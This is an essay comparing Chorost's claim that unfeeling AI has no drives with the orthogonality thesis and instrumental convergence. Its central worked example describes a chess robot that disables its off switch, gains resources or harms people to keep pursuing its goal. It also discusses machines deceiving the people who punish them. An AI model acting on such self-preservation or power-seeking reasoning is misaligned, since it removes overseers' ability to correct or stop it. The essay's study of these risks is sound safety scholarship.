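# Michael Chorost's view that AI lacks drives, compared with the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence

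## Chorost's argument that wanting requires feeling

Researchers who worry about advanced AI often describe a machine that pursues a goal so effectively that it harms people along the way. A common objection is that machines do not want anything, so no machine would do this. The American science writer Michael Chorost made this objection directly in "Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve", an April 2016 essay in the online magazine Slate. He argued that software feels nothing, so it wants nothing and has no reason to act against anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro hold instead that a system can pursue goals and protect itself without feeling anything.

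Before writing about AI, Chorost wrote about bodies and machines. In July 2001 he went from hard of hearing to totally deaf in four hours, according to his website. *Rebuilt* (2005) is his memoir of learning to hear again through a cochlear implant, a device that turns sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve. *World Wide Mind* (2011) is about whether brain data could let people communicate in new ways. His website biography lists no work on AI, and the latest essay under his name, Chorost (2025), in *Writing a Social Insect Civilization*, grew out of a book project about talking to extraterrestrials. The Slate argument is therefore best read as his view in 2016.

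Much of the dispute depends on which of two senses of "want" is meant. *Feeling* means conscious experience with a good or bad quality, such as pain, pleasure or hunger. Someone *wants* a thing *in the felt sense* when a feeling about it moves them toward it, as hunger moves a person toward bread. A *goal in the functional sense* is an outcome that a system reliably selects actions to bring about, whether or not the system feels anything.

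When a house cools, a metal coil in the thermostat contracts, a circuit closes and the furnace comes on. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) points out that nobody supposes the thermostat suffers from the cold, because detecting a change is different from having a sensation. Yet the thermostat does have a goal, in a very limited functional sense, which is to keep the room warm. Chorost meant wanting in the felt sense throughout. He wrote, "To value something, an entity has to be able to feel something."

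### The argument in five premises

Chorost's target was a scenario from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a machine far cleverer than people covers the Earth with some product and wipes out biological life in the process. Chorost's version of the product was solar panels. He made a practical objection first, that such a machine would need time and resources to invent the technology. Conn (2016), in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, a rebuttal for the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that works on risks from AI), accepted this and answered that a cleverer system might get both without anyone noticing. The deeper objection was that the machine would never start. It can be set out as follows:

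1. To threaten humanity, an AI must want some state of the world, and when people resist, it must want to overcome their resistance.
2. Wanting requires feeling.
3. Software feels nothing, and computer scientists do not know how to make it feel.
4. Feeling could arise in machines only if they evolved in a lethally complex environment, one that kills off the ineffective ones and rewards the effective.
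5. A machine that feels can have moral intuitions, and a machine that wants anything is exposed to human rewards and punishments.

Chorost uses premises 1 to 3 to argue that existing software is harmless because it lacks feeling. That leaves open the possibility that someone might one day build a dangerous AI by giving a machine feeling. He responds in premises 4 and 5 that the only way to do this would tend to produce machines with morals.

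The deduction in the first three premises works only if "want" means the same thing in premises 1 and 2. If it has the functional sense in both, premise 1 is plausible, since a machine that selects no actions toward any outcome is unlikely to fight anyone for one. But premise 2 is then false, because thermostats have functional goals and no feelings. If "want" has the felt sense in both, premise 2 is true almost by definition, but premise 1 needs a defense, because it is unclear why a machine would have to feel something about solar panels in order to cover the Earth with them.

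Chorost's answer was that "without wanting, there's no impetus to do anything," a line quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Let artificial intelligence evolve?*, a blogger's reply to the essay. He is claiming that felt wanting causes any agent to act, and that without it even a very intelligent system would do nothing. If that is right, the two senses of "want" always apply together in practice, and his argument succeeds.

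### Action without feeling

Conn disputed this causal claim by pointing out that Microsoft Office marks misspelled words without caring about spelling. Torres (2017) made a similar point in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, a reply to the magazine publisher Michael Shermer, who had quoted Chorost's line about wanting. Torres used the risk scholar Olle Häggström's example of a heat-seeking missile, which needs no emotion to strike its target.

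Some of these examples fit premise 1 better than others. A spell-checker fits poorly because it never meets resistance or has to work around an obstacle. Torres also mentioned a bulldozer that wrecks a city after someone wedges the throttle forward with a shoe, which shows that an unfeeling machine can do harm but has nothing to do with goals. The missile is a better example because it corrects its course when the target moves. Conn's robot, which has to reach a destination and ranks arriving above keeping to a set path, is better still. When it meets an obstacle, it looks for another route without any emotional attachment to the destination.

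Conn's strongest case is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google DeepMind. Chorost argued that a threatening AI would have to be able to imagine counteractions when it meets resistance. In Go, the resistance comes from an opponent trying to defeat the program's plans. AlphaGo searched through possible replies and picked moves that kept its chances of winning high, and in March 2016, a month before the Slate essay, it beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Within Go, it therefore met the part of premise 1 about resistance without any feeling that anyone could point to. Acting in the world would require much broader scope and more skill than playing a board game, but it is not obvious how feeling would help provide them.

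A defender of Chorost could say that AlphaGo's goal belonged to its programmers, who wanted it to win. Chorost called wanting essential to "any kind of independent action", and a program that does what its makers set it to do is arguably not independent. That is a fair description of the software, but software that isn't independent in this sense can still be dangerous. A missile with a faulty guidance system follows its target whatever its builders now wish. Animals also have goals that originated outside them. The SelfAwarePatterns blogger, who agreed with Chorost on premises 1 to 3, described people and animals as survival machines whose innate desires evolved because they helped to spread genes. Human hunger comes from evolution much as AlphaGo's objective came from DeepMind, and people still call the hunger their own.

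The same blogger conceded that there is a danger in giving badly programmed systems "too much unsupervised volition", which is hard to reconcile with that agreement. The blogger added that people had shown good sense so far, since humans still controlled military drones remotely and self-driving cars would make decisions only after exhaustive testing. This reassurance relies on human caution, but if software really had no impetus to do anything, there would be no volition to supervise. A commenter under the post saw the problem and wrote that a system with a programmed objective and the means to act on it can be very dangerous precisely because it is "dumb".

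### Evidence from brains

Humans and other animals, which do want things in the felt sense, provide a test of premise 2 in addition to machines. If their wanting turned out always to depend on feeling, Chorost's claim would at least be a good generalisation from the known cases.

The most famous evidence for Chorost's view comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio described patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. They scored normally on intelligence tests, but their emotions were flat and their bad decisions ruined their lives. One spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for his next appointment, then immediately accepted the second when Damasio suggested it. A reader could understandably see this as intelligence without drive.

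Damasio's group tested the idea with a card game. Players start with $2,000 of play money and turn over 100 cards, choosing each from one of four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry penalties that produce a net loss of $250 every ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card but have smaller penalties, so they produce a net gain of $250 every ten cards. In a 1997 experiment, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues compared ten healthy players with six patients who had ventromedial damage, and measured how much they sweated. The healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, and began to avoid the bad decks, before they could say what was wrong with them. The patients showed no such response and kept choosing badly. Three of the six eventually worked out which decks were bad and said so correctly, but kept picking from them.

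The finding that patients could know better and still choose badly supports the view that emotion helps people choose well, but it is weaker support for premise 2. The patients still wanted things. They kept playing and kept reaching for the $100 decks, which looks like wanting with poor foresight. Sweating is also a bodily response, not a feeling, and by Bechara and Damasio's own account it influenced the players' choices before they knew which decks were better.

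Later studies have raised doubts about the experiment. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players more closely and found that those who chose well could usually already say which decks were better. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer opened with a run of wins, and patients with ventromedial damage then did as well as healthy people. The patients' trouble may have been in unlearning a good first impression. The patient who struggled to choose between two dates had a real human difficulty, but a scheduling program can avoid it with a rule to take the earlier date.

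The evidence on the other side comes mostly from Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan. Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguished "liking" a reward, which they measured by a rat's lip-licking and other facial reactions to sugar, from "wanting" it, the pull that the reward exerts on behaviour. The two usually go together. The researchers used a toxin to destroy up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the reward areas of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But they licked their lips as much as ever when sugar solution reached their tongues, so they apparently still felt pleasure even though they no longer pursued food.

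Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues (2003) found the reverse pattern in mice with a mutation that raises dopamine between nerve cells by about 70 per cent. These mice ate and drank more than ordinary mice. In a runway with something sweet at the far end, they left the start box faster, paused less and were harder to distract. But their facial reactions to sugar were no stronger. So wanting can increase or decrease while pleasure stays the same.

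This evidence rules out the simple view that creatures pursue things because, and to the extent that, those things feel good, but Chorost could still be right that wanting requires a feeling of some other kind. A mouse with extra dopamine may feel a stronger craving, as people with addictions report craving drugs they no longer enjoy. Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks because he means a brain process that may or may not reach consciousness, and facial reactions and running speeds cannot show whether it did.

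Piotr Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger (2005) studied people because people can report what they feel. They asked students to sort faces on a screen by sex. Before each visible face, a happy, neutral or angry face flashed up for about 16 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. The students then rated their mood and poured themselves a fruit-flavoured drink. Thirsty students poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, and in a second experiment they were willing to pay more for the drink. Their reported mood did not change.

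This is the most direct evidence against premise 2, because the students' wanting changed without any matching change in feeling that they could detect. It is not very strong. Each experiment used only a few dozen people, and research on hidden cues of this kind has a poor record of replication. Chorost could also reasonably reply that the effect was strongest in people who were thirsty, and thirst is a feeling. The hidden faces may have strengthened or weakened a felt desire without being able to create one. None of these experiments could show wanting with no feeling at all, since every subject was an animal that presumably felt a good deal. They do show that wanting and feeling are less closely linked than Chorost assumed in the only creatures where anyone has examined the link.

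The intuition behind premise 2 still appears in writing more recent than the essay. *Golems auditors and AI* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, raises the question of whether a language model that acts as if it wants to take over the world could *really* want it, or want anything. It compares the model to the Auditors in Terry Pratchett's fantasy novels, nearly emotionless beings who take on human bodies, find themselves hungry and in pain, and start to want things. The comparison illustrates the felt sense well. But the Auditors make the bodies to understand humans and so control them better, which means they already had a project that was bad for people. Pratchett did give them one emotion, a hatred of disorder, so Chorost could count even them as support for his view. Still, the Auditors threatened humans before their bodies gave them hunger and taste.

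### Evolving machines that feel

Few of Chorost's critics dispute premise 3, that software feels nothing and that nobody knows how to change this. Conn responded that this does not matter, since nobody has explained why an advanced AI would need sensations. Chorost thought it would need them to become moral, and at this point his essay moves from reassurance to a proposal.

Chorost proposed letting machines "recapitulate the evolutionary process in which sensations became valuable". Engineers would fill a harsh environment with robots that have many sensors and manipulators for detecting and responding to threats. The robots would build copies of themselves, or have factories do so, and pass on whatever had worked to their "children". Chorost expected that after enough generations, some of the robots would begin to have sensations.

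Two months earlier, The Conversation's *Evolving our way to artificial intelligence* (2016) had also suggested that evolution might be needed to build digital counterparts to humans. It cited work by Jeffrey Edlund and colleagues (2011), who evolved simple simulated creatures and found that integrated information, which some theorists regard as a measure of consciousness, rose as the creatures became fitter. For anyone who accepts that theory, the result slightly supports the idea that selection can push a system toward having experiences. But the Conversation article said only that evolution might be needed, and its goal was a machine that can do many different things instead of one.

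Premise 4, that feeling can arise only through evolution, is a much stronger claim. The support for it is that animals came to feel through evolution, which shows that evolution can produce feeling but not that nothing else can. According to Conn, Chorost also held that a machine with wants like ours could not be purely electronic, because human wants are biochemical. Conn replied that aeroplanes have none of a bird's biochemistry, yet fly higher and faster. The analogy works well for abilities like flying or planning, but it is less convincing for feeling, because nobody can say what would demonstrate feeling in a machine the way leaving the ground demonstrates flight.

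The SelfAwarePatterns blogger disagreed with Chorost about what a lethal environment full of robots would produce, and argued that he had treated creatures like us as the natural end point of evolution. The history of life gives little evidence for that view. Human-level intelligence evolved once, in a species that nearly went extinct, and it seems to have depended on an unusual combination of dexterity and brainpower. Borrowing a comparison from the psychologist Steven Pinker, the blogger said that an elephant might think of the trunk as the summit of evolution, and that humans make the same mistake about their minds. Such an environment would most likely produce something very good at surviving in it, and the blogger thought that even an unintelligent product could be as dangerous as a virulent virus.

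Premise 5 makes the further step from feeling to morality look short. Chorost wrote that a system could have moral intuitions "the instant" it had sensations. The first would be something like "energy is good, no energy is bad", and reciprocity and an aversion to harming kin might come later. The blogger's counterexample was the shark, a great evolutionary success that eats its siblings in the womb. Sharks presumably have sensations and have existed for several hundred million years. If feeling were enough to set a creature on the way to something like human morality, they should have made some progress by now.

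Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, share Chorost's starting point that a robot's morality should grow out of its own bodily experience and internal values. But they argue that a moral robot needs seven kinds of competence, and internal values that arise from its body are only the first. Another is the development of moral principles through interaction with other agents. A robot that evolved by outlasting its rivals would have interacted with other agents, though perhaps not in the way they meant.

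The most awkward part of Chorost's proposal is his example of a first moral intuition, "Energy is good, no energy is bad", which is a preference for getting resources and staying in operation. Omohundro lists very similar tendencies among his "basic AI drives", which he expects goal-seeking systems in general to have unless designers counteract them. In 2016 Chorost could say that computers did not even want to keep existing, but he planned to breed machines that do. The blogger concluded that such machines would have "their own survival agendas", which might clash badly with human interests, and that this would be everything Bostrom feared. The blogger saw no reason to run the risk, since useful machines such as self-driving cars need no evolved instincts.

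The rest of premise 5 concerns reward and punishment. Chorost argued that an AI that wants anything can be made to suffer for behaving badly, so in a world that humans dominate it will have to learn that some things are right and others wrong. It would also have to bargain for goods in a human economy, which would put it on the "escalator of reason" that he credited with making people less violent over the centuries. Conn replied that any child knows you can also avoid punishment by not getting caught. A clever enough machine might learn to deceive the people who punish it, or might do harm too complicated for them to recognise.

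Chorost's mechanism therefore works only if humans can see what the machine is doing and stop it. They may well be able to do that with early, clumsy robots, but Bostrom's scenario is about a machine with which they no longer can, so Chorost has assumed the point in dispute. Conn noted that even if the escalator does run in the direction Chorost described, humans' own progress on it was slow and violent, and Chorost did not explain how people would survive the machines' early stages.

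## Bostrom's and Omohundro's case that goals need no feelings

Bostrom and Omohundro both start from what a system does and leave aside what it feels. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He used "goal" in this functional sense whether engineers built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. The case combines a claim about which goals an intelligent system could have with a claim about what it will tend to do whichever goal it has.

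### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on its final goals, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which leaves out wisdom, moral sense and feeling. A machine that planned brilliantly to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island would be highly intelligent in this sense.

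An obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would learn what is good and would then be moved to do it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would have disagreed, because he thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. But Hume may have been wrong, so Bostrom described three ways in which the thesis could still hold:

- An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do.
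- An agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate on their own.
- Engineers might build a system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, yet which still steers toward whatever final goal they gave it.

The alien system matters most for the dispute with Chorost. It has no counterpart to desire, so it avoids the objection that talk of an agent's "desires" assumes feelings. Bostrom said the thesis would hold if someone could build such a system, but he did not show that anyone could.

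The thesis concerns what is possible. Bostrom added in a footnote that it might not be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal, including one that respects humans. He also thought that a machine devoted to computing the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values, but that is a separate claim about engineering. Stuart Armstrong's *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* defends a narrower thesis, closer to engineering, that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely wide range of goals.

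### The chess robot

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His usual example is a chess-playing robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gave the robot a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. The number rises with each game the robot wins against a good player. The robot takes whichever action has the highest expected utility, meaning the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. It would win no games if it were unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it.

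Suppose, using made-up figures, that the robot can win 100 games a day for ten days, and that there is a 50 per cent chance its owner will switch it off for good after day one. If it leaves the switch alone, it wins 100 games on day one and has an even chance of winning another 900, so its expected total is 100 + 0.5 × 900 = 550 wins. If it disables the switch, which takes as long as 5 games, it wins 1,000 − 5 = 995.

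| Expected wins | Goal covers all ten days | Goal covers day one only |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 550 | 100 |
| Disable the switch | 995 | 95 |

With a ten-day goal, the robot disables the switch. It would do so even if the chance of shutdown were only 1 per cent, because a 1 per cent chance of losing 900 games is an expected loss of 9 games, and disabling the switch means playing 5 fewer games.

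If the utility function counts only the wins on day one, the robot has no reason to disable the switch, because a shutdown that night wouldn't reduce those wins. Bostrom allowed for this by applying his self-preservation argument to final goals that extend some way into the future. A short time span isn't a complete safeguard, though. If there is instead a 50 per cent chance that the owner will switch the robot off at noon on day one, leaving the switch working reduces the expected number of wins by 25, so disabling it is worthwhile again.

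Designers could counteract the drive by changing the robot's utility function. If they subtracted 1,000 points for tampering with the switch, the robot would leave it alone. But Omohundro pointed out that the simple utility function subtracts nothing for murder, so a robot that expected a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it would have a reason to kill that person. It would also have reasons to break into other computers for processing power, to rob banks to pay for chess tutors, and to resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess.

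Bostrom called the general pattern instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, because staying in operation, keeping their present goals, and gaining intelligence, technology and resources help achieve almost any final goal.

No step in the chess example involves a feeling. The example does require a goal with a long enough time span, a robot that can predict how a shutdown would affect its winnings, and a switch the robot can act on. Ordinary chess programs don't meet the last condition. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from a Utrecht University project, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves it searches, so extra computing power would never lead it to look for plans outside the game. This is true of AlphaGo, which could not have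 considered unplugging anything, but not of a robot that can move around a room and has a model of the world that includes its own switch.

### The word "drive"

Omohundro's term "AI drive" made his argument easy to misread. Bostrom granted in his sixth footnote that the term is short and evocative, but warned that it suggests a felt urge that people can sometimes resist by willpower. He gave the example of filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies because it averts trouble that would get in the way of many other aims. Yet nobody would normally say that people have a drive to file their taxes. They file because of what would happen if they didn't, and the chess robot disables its switch for the same sort of reason.

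Omohundro sometimes used the language of feeling himself. In his 2008 talk he imagined designers who make a machine so revolted by changing its own code that doing so makes it "feel nauseous". He predicted that the machine would get around this by building a second machine to run the improved code. In that example the machine's goal drives it to act despite the feeling.

Omohundro (2016) answered the objection about emotion in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, published in January, three months before Chorost's essay. He complained that critics kept telling him his argument "only applies to emotional systems" or only to evolved ones, and he replied by reducing each drive to a single conditional. For example, if your goal is to play good chess, and you play no chess while you are off, then you should try to stay on. He held that this applies to anything trying to accomplish something,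 including companies, insect hives and bacteria. Bacteria are the most useful example, since they swim toward food and few people believe that they feel hungry.

The reply is right that the reasoning contains no premise about emotion. But Chorost could accept the conditional and still deny that a computer ever tries to accomplish anything.

### Where Chorost and Bostrom actually conflict

Premises 1 to 3 of Chorost's argument amount to a denial that software has goals. Neither the orthogonality thesis nor instrumental convergence contradicts that. The orthogonality thesis is about which final goals could go with which levels of intelligence, and it could be true even if nobody ever built a machine with a final goal. Instrumental convergence describes what follows once an agent has a goal. Answering the premises therefore requires examples of unfeeling systems that do pursue goals, as AlphaGo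 did within Go.

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks, much as Chorost does, why a superintelligent machine couldn't play chess, direct air traffic and manage someone's money without wanting to do any of it. Gallow calls this a fair concern but sets it aside. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial answer. Highly capable systems may not have to be agents, but people will probably choose to make them so, because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour. A language model alone is not much of an agent, but developers can make it part of one by adding software that takes an objective from a user, gets a plan from the model and carries out the plan.

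Chorost also remarked that computers do not even want to keep existing. Bostrom would agree that an AI need not value its survival for its own sake, but he claims it would still act to survive when survival helped it achieve another goal.

The real conflict is over premise 5, where Chorost argued that feeling, punishment and the "escalator of reason" would make a machine with wants moral. If this were inevitable, a highly intelligent machine with wants could not keep just any final goal, and the orthogonality thesis would be false of such machines. Bostrom anticipated a similar objection. He replied that even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is bound to act on them, a machine might plan perfectly yet lack the faculty needed to understand them. Chorost cannot easily reject this reply, because he thought that existing software lacks just such a faculty,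 namely feeling.

Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit that bears on machines that do feel. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, and when Tuesday came he would suffer as much as anyone. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom argued that the man could still be an excellent planner. The example also counts against Chorost, because the man has all the ordinary feelings as well as intelligence and still has very strange priorities. A thought experiment shows only that such a mind is conceivable, but the orthogonality thesis claims little more than that. Chorost could still make the weaker claim that feeling machines would *usually* become moral, which the thesis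 would not rule out.

Bostrom was also wary of good behaviour that depends on incentives. A machine whose final goal is to compute digits of pi might promote human welfare as long as that was the best way to get more digits. If it came to expect that destroying humanity would yield more digits, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". The same warning applies to a machine that behaves well only because humans can punish it.

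### A formal model

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) put the argument about resources into mathematical form. Their model universe consists of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and these actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's final state, and it always follows the best available plan. The two researchers ask what happens to a region the agent does not care about, such as one where people live.

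In this model, extra resources never make the agent worse off, because it can leave them unused. Suppose the agent could get more utility from the other regions by using resources from the human region than it could get without taking any, and that collecting those resources yields at least as many resources as it uses. Then every optimal plan includes taking them.

The agent still takes the resources if it cares only a little about the human region. Let Δ be the most that the state of the region can change the agent's utility. The agent takes the resources whenever they let it get more than *u* + Δ elsewhere. For example, an agent that can get 100 elsewhere without the resources and 130 with them is certain to take them if Δ is less than 30.

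Their toy example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It scores points for 1s, and some regions count for more than others. If the human region counts for nothing and there are enough 0s elsewhere to use the energy on, every optimal plan burns all the bits in the human region or all but one. If the region does count, the agent still leaves at most one 0 there and turns the rest into 1s or burns them, though the inhabitants might have preferred a different pattern. So an agent that cares about what happens in their region doesn't protect them unless it cares about the same things they do.

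Chorost suggests that machines would have to bargain for goods in a human economy, but the model's agent trades only while trading brings in more than it could get by force or other means.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their agent always finds the best plan, which comes close to assuming it knows everything. They also acknowledged that the agent is outside the universe it acts on, so they could represent its death only crudely, as an event that leaves it with no effective actions. The model therefore supports the drive to acquire resources better than it supports the drive to avoid shutdown. Because the model assumes from the start that the agent has a utility function, it cannot show whether Chorost was right about premises 1 to 3.

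### How much converges

Recent philosophical critics mostly grant, at least for the sake of argument, that AI systems will have goals, but they dispute how much follows from that. Bostrom reasoned that because certain things would help with a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow replies that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to get it, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. This objection doesn't apply to the chess example, which counts the games the robot would miss while disabling the switch. If it would miss 500 games instead of 5, the robot would do better to leave the switch alone.

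Gallow then tests the broader claim by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. In more complicated decisions, it is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and making choices that allow more choices later. For example, if a game offers a different prize on each of five days and ends when the player takes one, the first prize has only a one-in-five chance of being the player's favourite, so a player with random tastes will probably wait.

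Keeping choices open can conflict with staying in operation. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that leaves no further choices or play a round of Russian roulette that leads to another choice if it survives. If all else is equal, an agent with random desires will tend to favour roulette. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false".

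Even the claim that agents tend to keep their present goals is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that abandoning a goal does not make an agent fail to take a necessary means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the abandoned one.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if many agents will pursue power, it does not follow that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only that stronger claim supports a prediction of catastrophe. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar comparison with countries, which may seek power without trying to destroy every rival.

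Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), as he had in an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Turner's group considered all the ways of shuffling rewards among the states an agent could reach. They proved that, in certain environments, most shuffles favour staying on, because an agent can reach many other states by staying on but none from shutdown. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most shuffles now favour entering Dreamland. Either real agents would go there, which gives designers an easy way to make them harmless, or they would recognise that Dreamland is hardly different from being off, in which case counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

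Tarsney gives the best reply to these critics, answering Gallow and Thorstad's earlier paper by defending a limited version of the thesis. He treats power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, including the odds it can give to each. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival is usually such an option, because a surviving agent can normally get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, and it can also do other things.

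Gallow objects that some definitions of power make it valuable only in the trivial way that free birthday candles are, since having them can do no harm. Tarsney answers that when an option expands what an agent can do in every direction, almost any agent would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. This is a nontrivial prediction about behaviour, and it doesn't depend on the agent feeling anything.

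Tarsney concedes that most real choices open some possibilities and close others. A measure of power can still predict the likelier choice in some of these cases, but he proves that no measure can do so for every pair of options without some knowledge of the agent's goals. An agent that is happy with most outcomes will want the power to prevent the few bad ones, while an agent that likes very few outcomes will want the power to secure those. He expects the thesis to predict most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and perhaps little about agents that live among many rivals, where seeking power is risky. Tarsney's version therefore predicts more about the machine that mainly concerned Bostrom, one that no longer has serious rivals, than about the machines Chorost imagined learning morality in a world that humans still dominate.

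## Other sceptics who say machines have no drives

Several better-known writers have also argued that machines will not turn on people because they have no drives, but their reasons differ from Chorost's. The philosophers John Searle and Margaret Boden argued that machines have no inner life or no needs, so nothing can matter to them. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that machines lack the urge to dominate because that urge came from evolution. Sceptics like Pinker can accept that machines have goals, so examples of unfeeling machines with goals do not answer their argument.

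### Searle on real motives

Searle's most famous argument is a 1980 thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese characters so well that people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only follows rules for handling symbols, cannot understand anything just by running a program.

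In October 2014 Searle applied this argument to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the New York Review of Books. He wrote that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so they will not rise up and kill people by themselves. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017) quotes his reasoning at length. He argued that when a person adds 2 and 2, the adding happens whatever anyone else thinks, but a pocket calculator only goes through electrical changes, which a conscious being can interpret as addition. He granted that an unconscious machine could fly a plane or win at chess, but thought that a malicious one would need real malice, and that real malice requires consciousness.

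This is very close to Chorost's premise 2, that wanting requires feeling, though Searle required consciousness in general rather than feelings in particular. Searle was also less strict about how a machine might become conscious, which Chorost thought could happen only through evolution. Searle allowed that an artificial brain might produce consciousness from some other material, just as an artificial heart pumps blood without muscle tissue, as long as it duplicated what the brain does instead of simulating it.

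Searle's point about observers works better for sums than for actions. Whether a calculator has added two numbers may depend on how people read its display, but a robot that breaks its off switch has broken it however people interpret the act. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, replied that Searle had things backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. He added that many of the dangers involve no malice. For example, a machine built to earn approval might alter the people who give it. Bostrom's machine that covers the Earth in solar panels isn't malicious either, so Searle was answering a fear of malice that Bostrom's argument does not depend on.

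In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström gave a more careful reply, which grants Searle's view of consciousness for the sake of argument. He pointed out that Searle accepted that a computer copy of a brain could in principle reproduce all of a person's outward behaviour. Such a copy must contain something that functions as desires do, even if it feels nothing. Häggström called these states "z-desires", where the z stands for zombie.

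His everyday example is a chess program that improves by playing against itself. Its z-desire is to win, but in certain positions it also develops a strong tendency to move both rooks to the c-file, though no programmer told it to. The program has therefore acquired an instrumental goal without consciousness. Searle's argument would have to rule this out for Bostrom's machine. However, the program only plays chess, so the example cannot show that a program would form such a goal about people.

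### Boden on needs

Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, did not share Chorost's confidence that software feels nothing. In the Oxford University Press interview *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness* (2016), she said that nobody understands conscious experience well enough to assert or deny that computers could have it. She also held that emotions are partly mechanisms for deciding what to do first when goals conflict, and that programs can model this part. Her example was MINDER, which simulates a nursemaid with several babies to feed, watch and rescue from ditches. It distinguishes urgent tasks from those that can wait and schedules the nursemaid's actions accordingly.

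Two years later, Boden (2018), in *Public Lecture by Professor Margaret Boden*, argued that computers cannot care about anything. She said people care because they have needs, and adopt goals only in relation to those needs. Computers have no needs "and, therefore, no real goals either". In the essay version, *Robot says*, she compared AI systems to a Henry James character who discovers that nobody has ever really mattered to him. Her New York Times obituary quoted the essay's line that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling", which Currier (2025) reproduces in *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88*.

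Boden's conclusion resembles premise 2, but her argument depends more on needs than on feelings, so she has to say what counts as a need. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when it runs low on power. One commenter on *Meh bots* (2018), a Conscious Entities blog post about Boden's lecture, called this exactly analogous to hunger. Another replied that the machine is only a clever arrangement of switches and wants power no more than a lamp wants to shine. Boden would presumably have agreed with the second commenter, but the vacuum cleaner behaves the same way whichever of them is right.

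In *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, Boden (2018) said that robots "don't want anything" and so will not take over, but she conceded that they "might come up with solutions which don't suit us". The Conscious Entities blogger imagined a self-driving car that would be dangerous even though nothing mattered to it, because it would avoid collisions by forcing everyone else off the road.

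The same blogger posed a dilemma for anyone who traces desire to the conscious feeling of hunger. If that feeling helps cause behaviour, it is part of the natural world, and machines could in principle have it. If it causes nothing, it cannot be what moves people to eat. Chorost would choose the first option, since he wanted to breed machines that feel. But he would then need to explain why feeling is the only natural cause that can move an agent to act.

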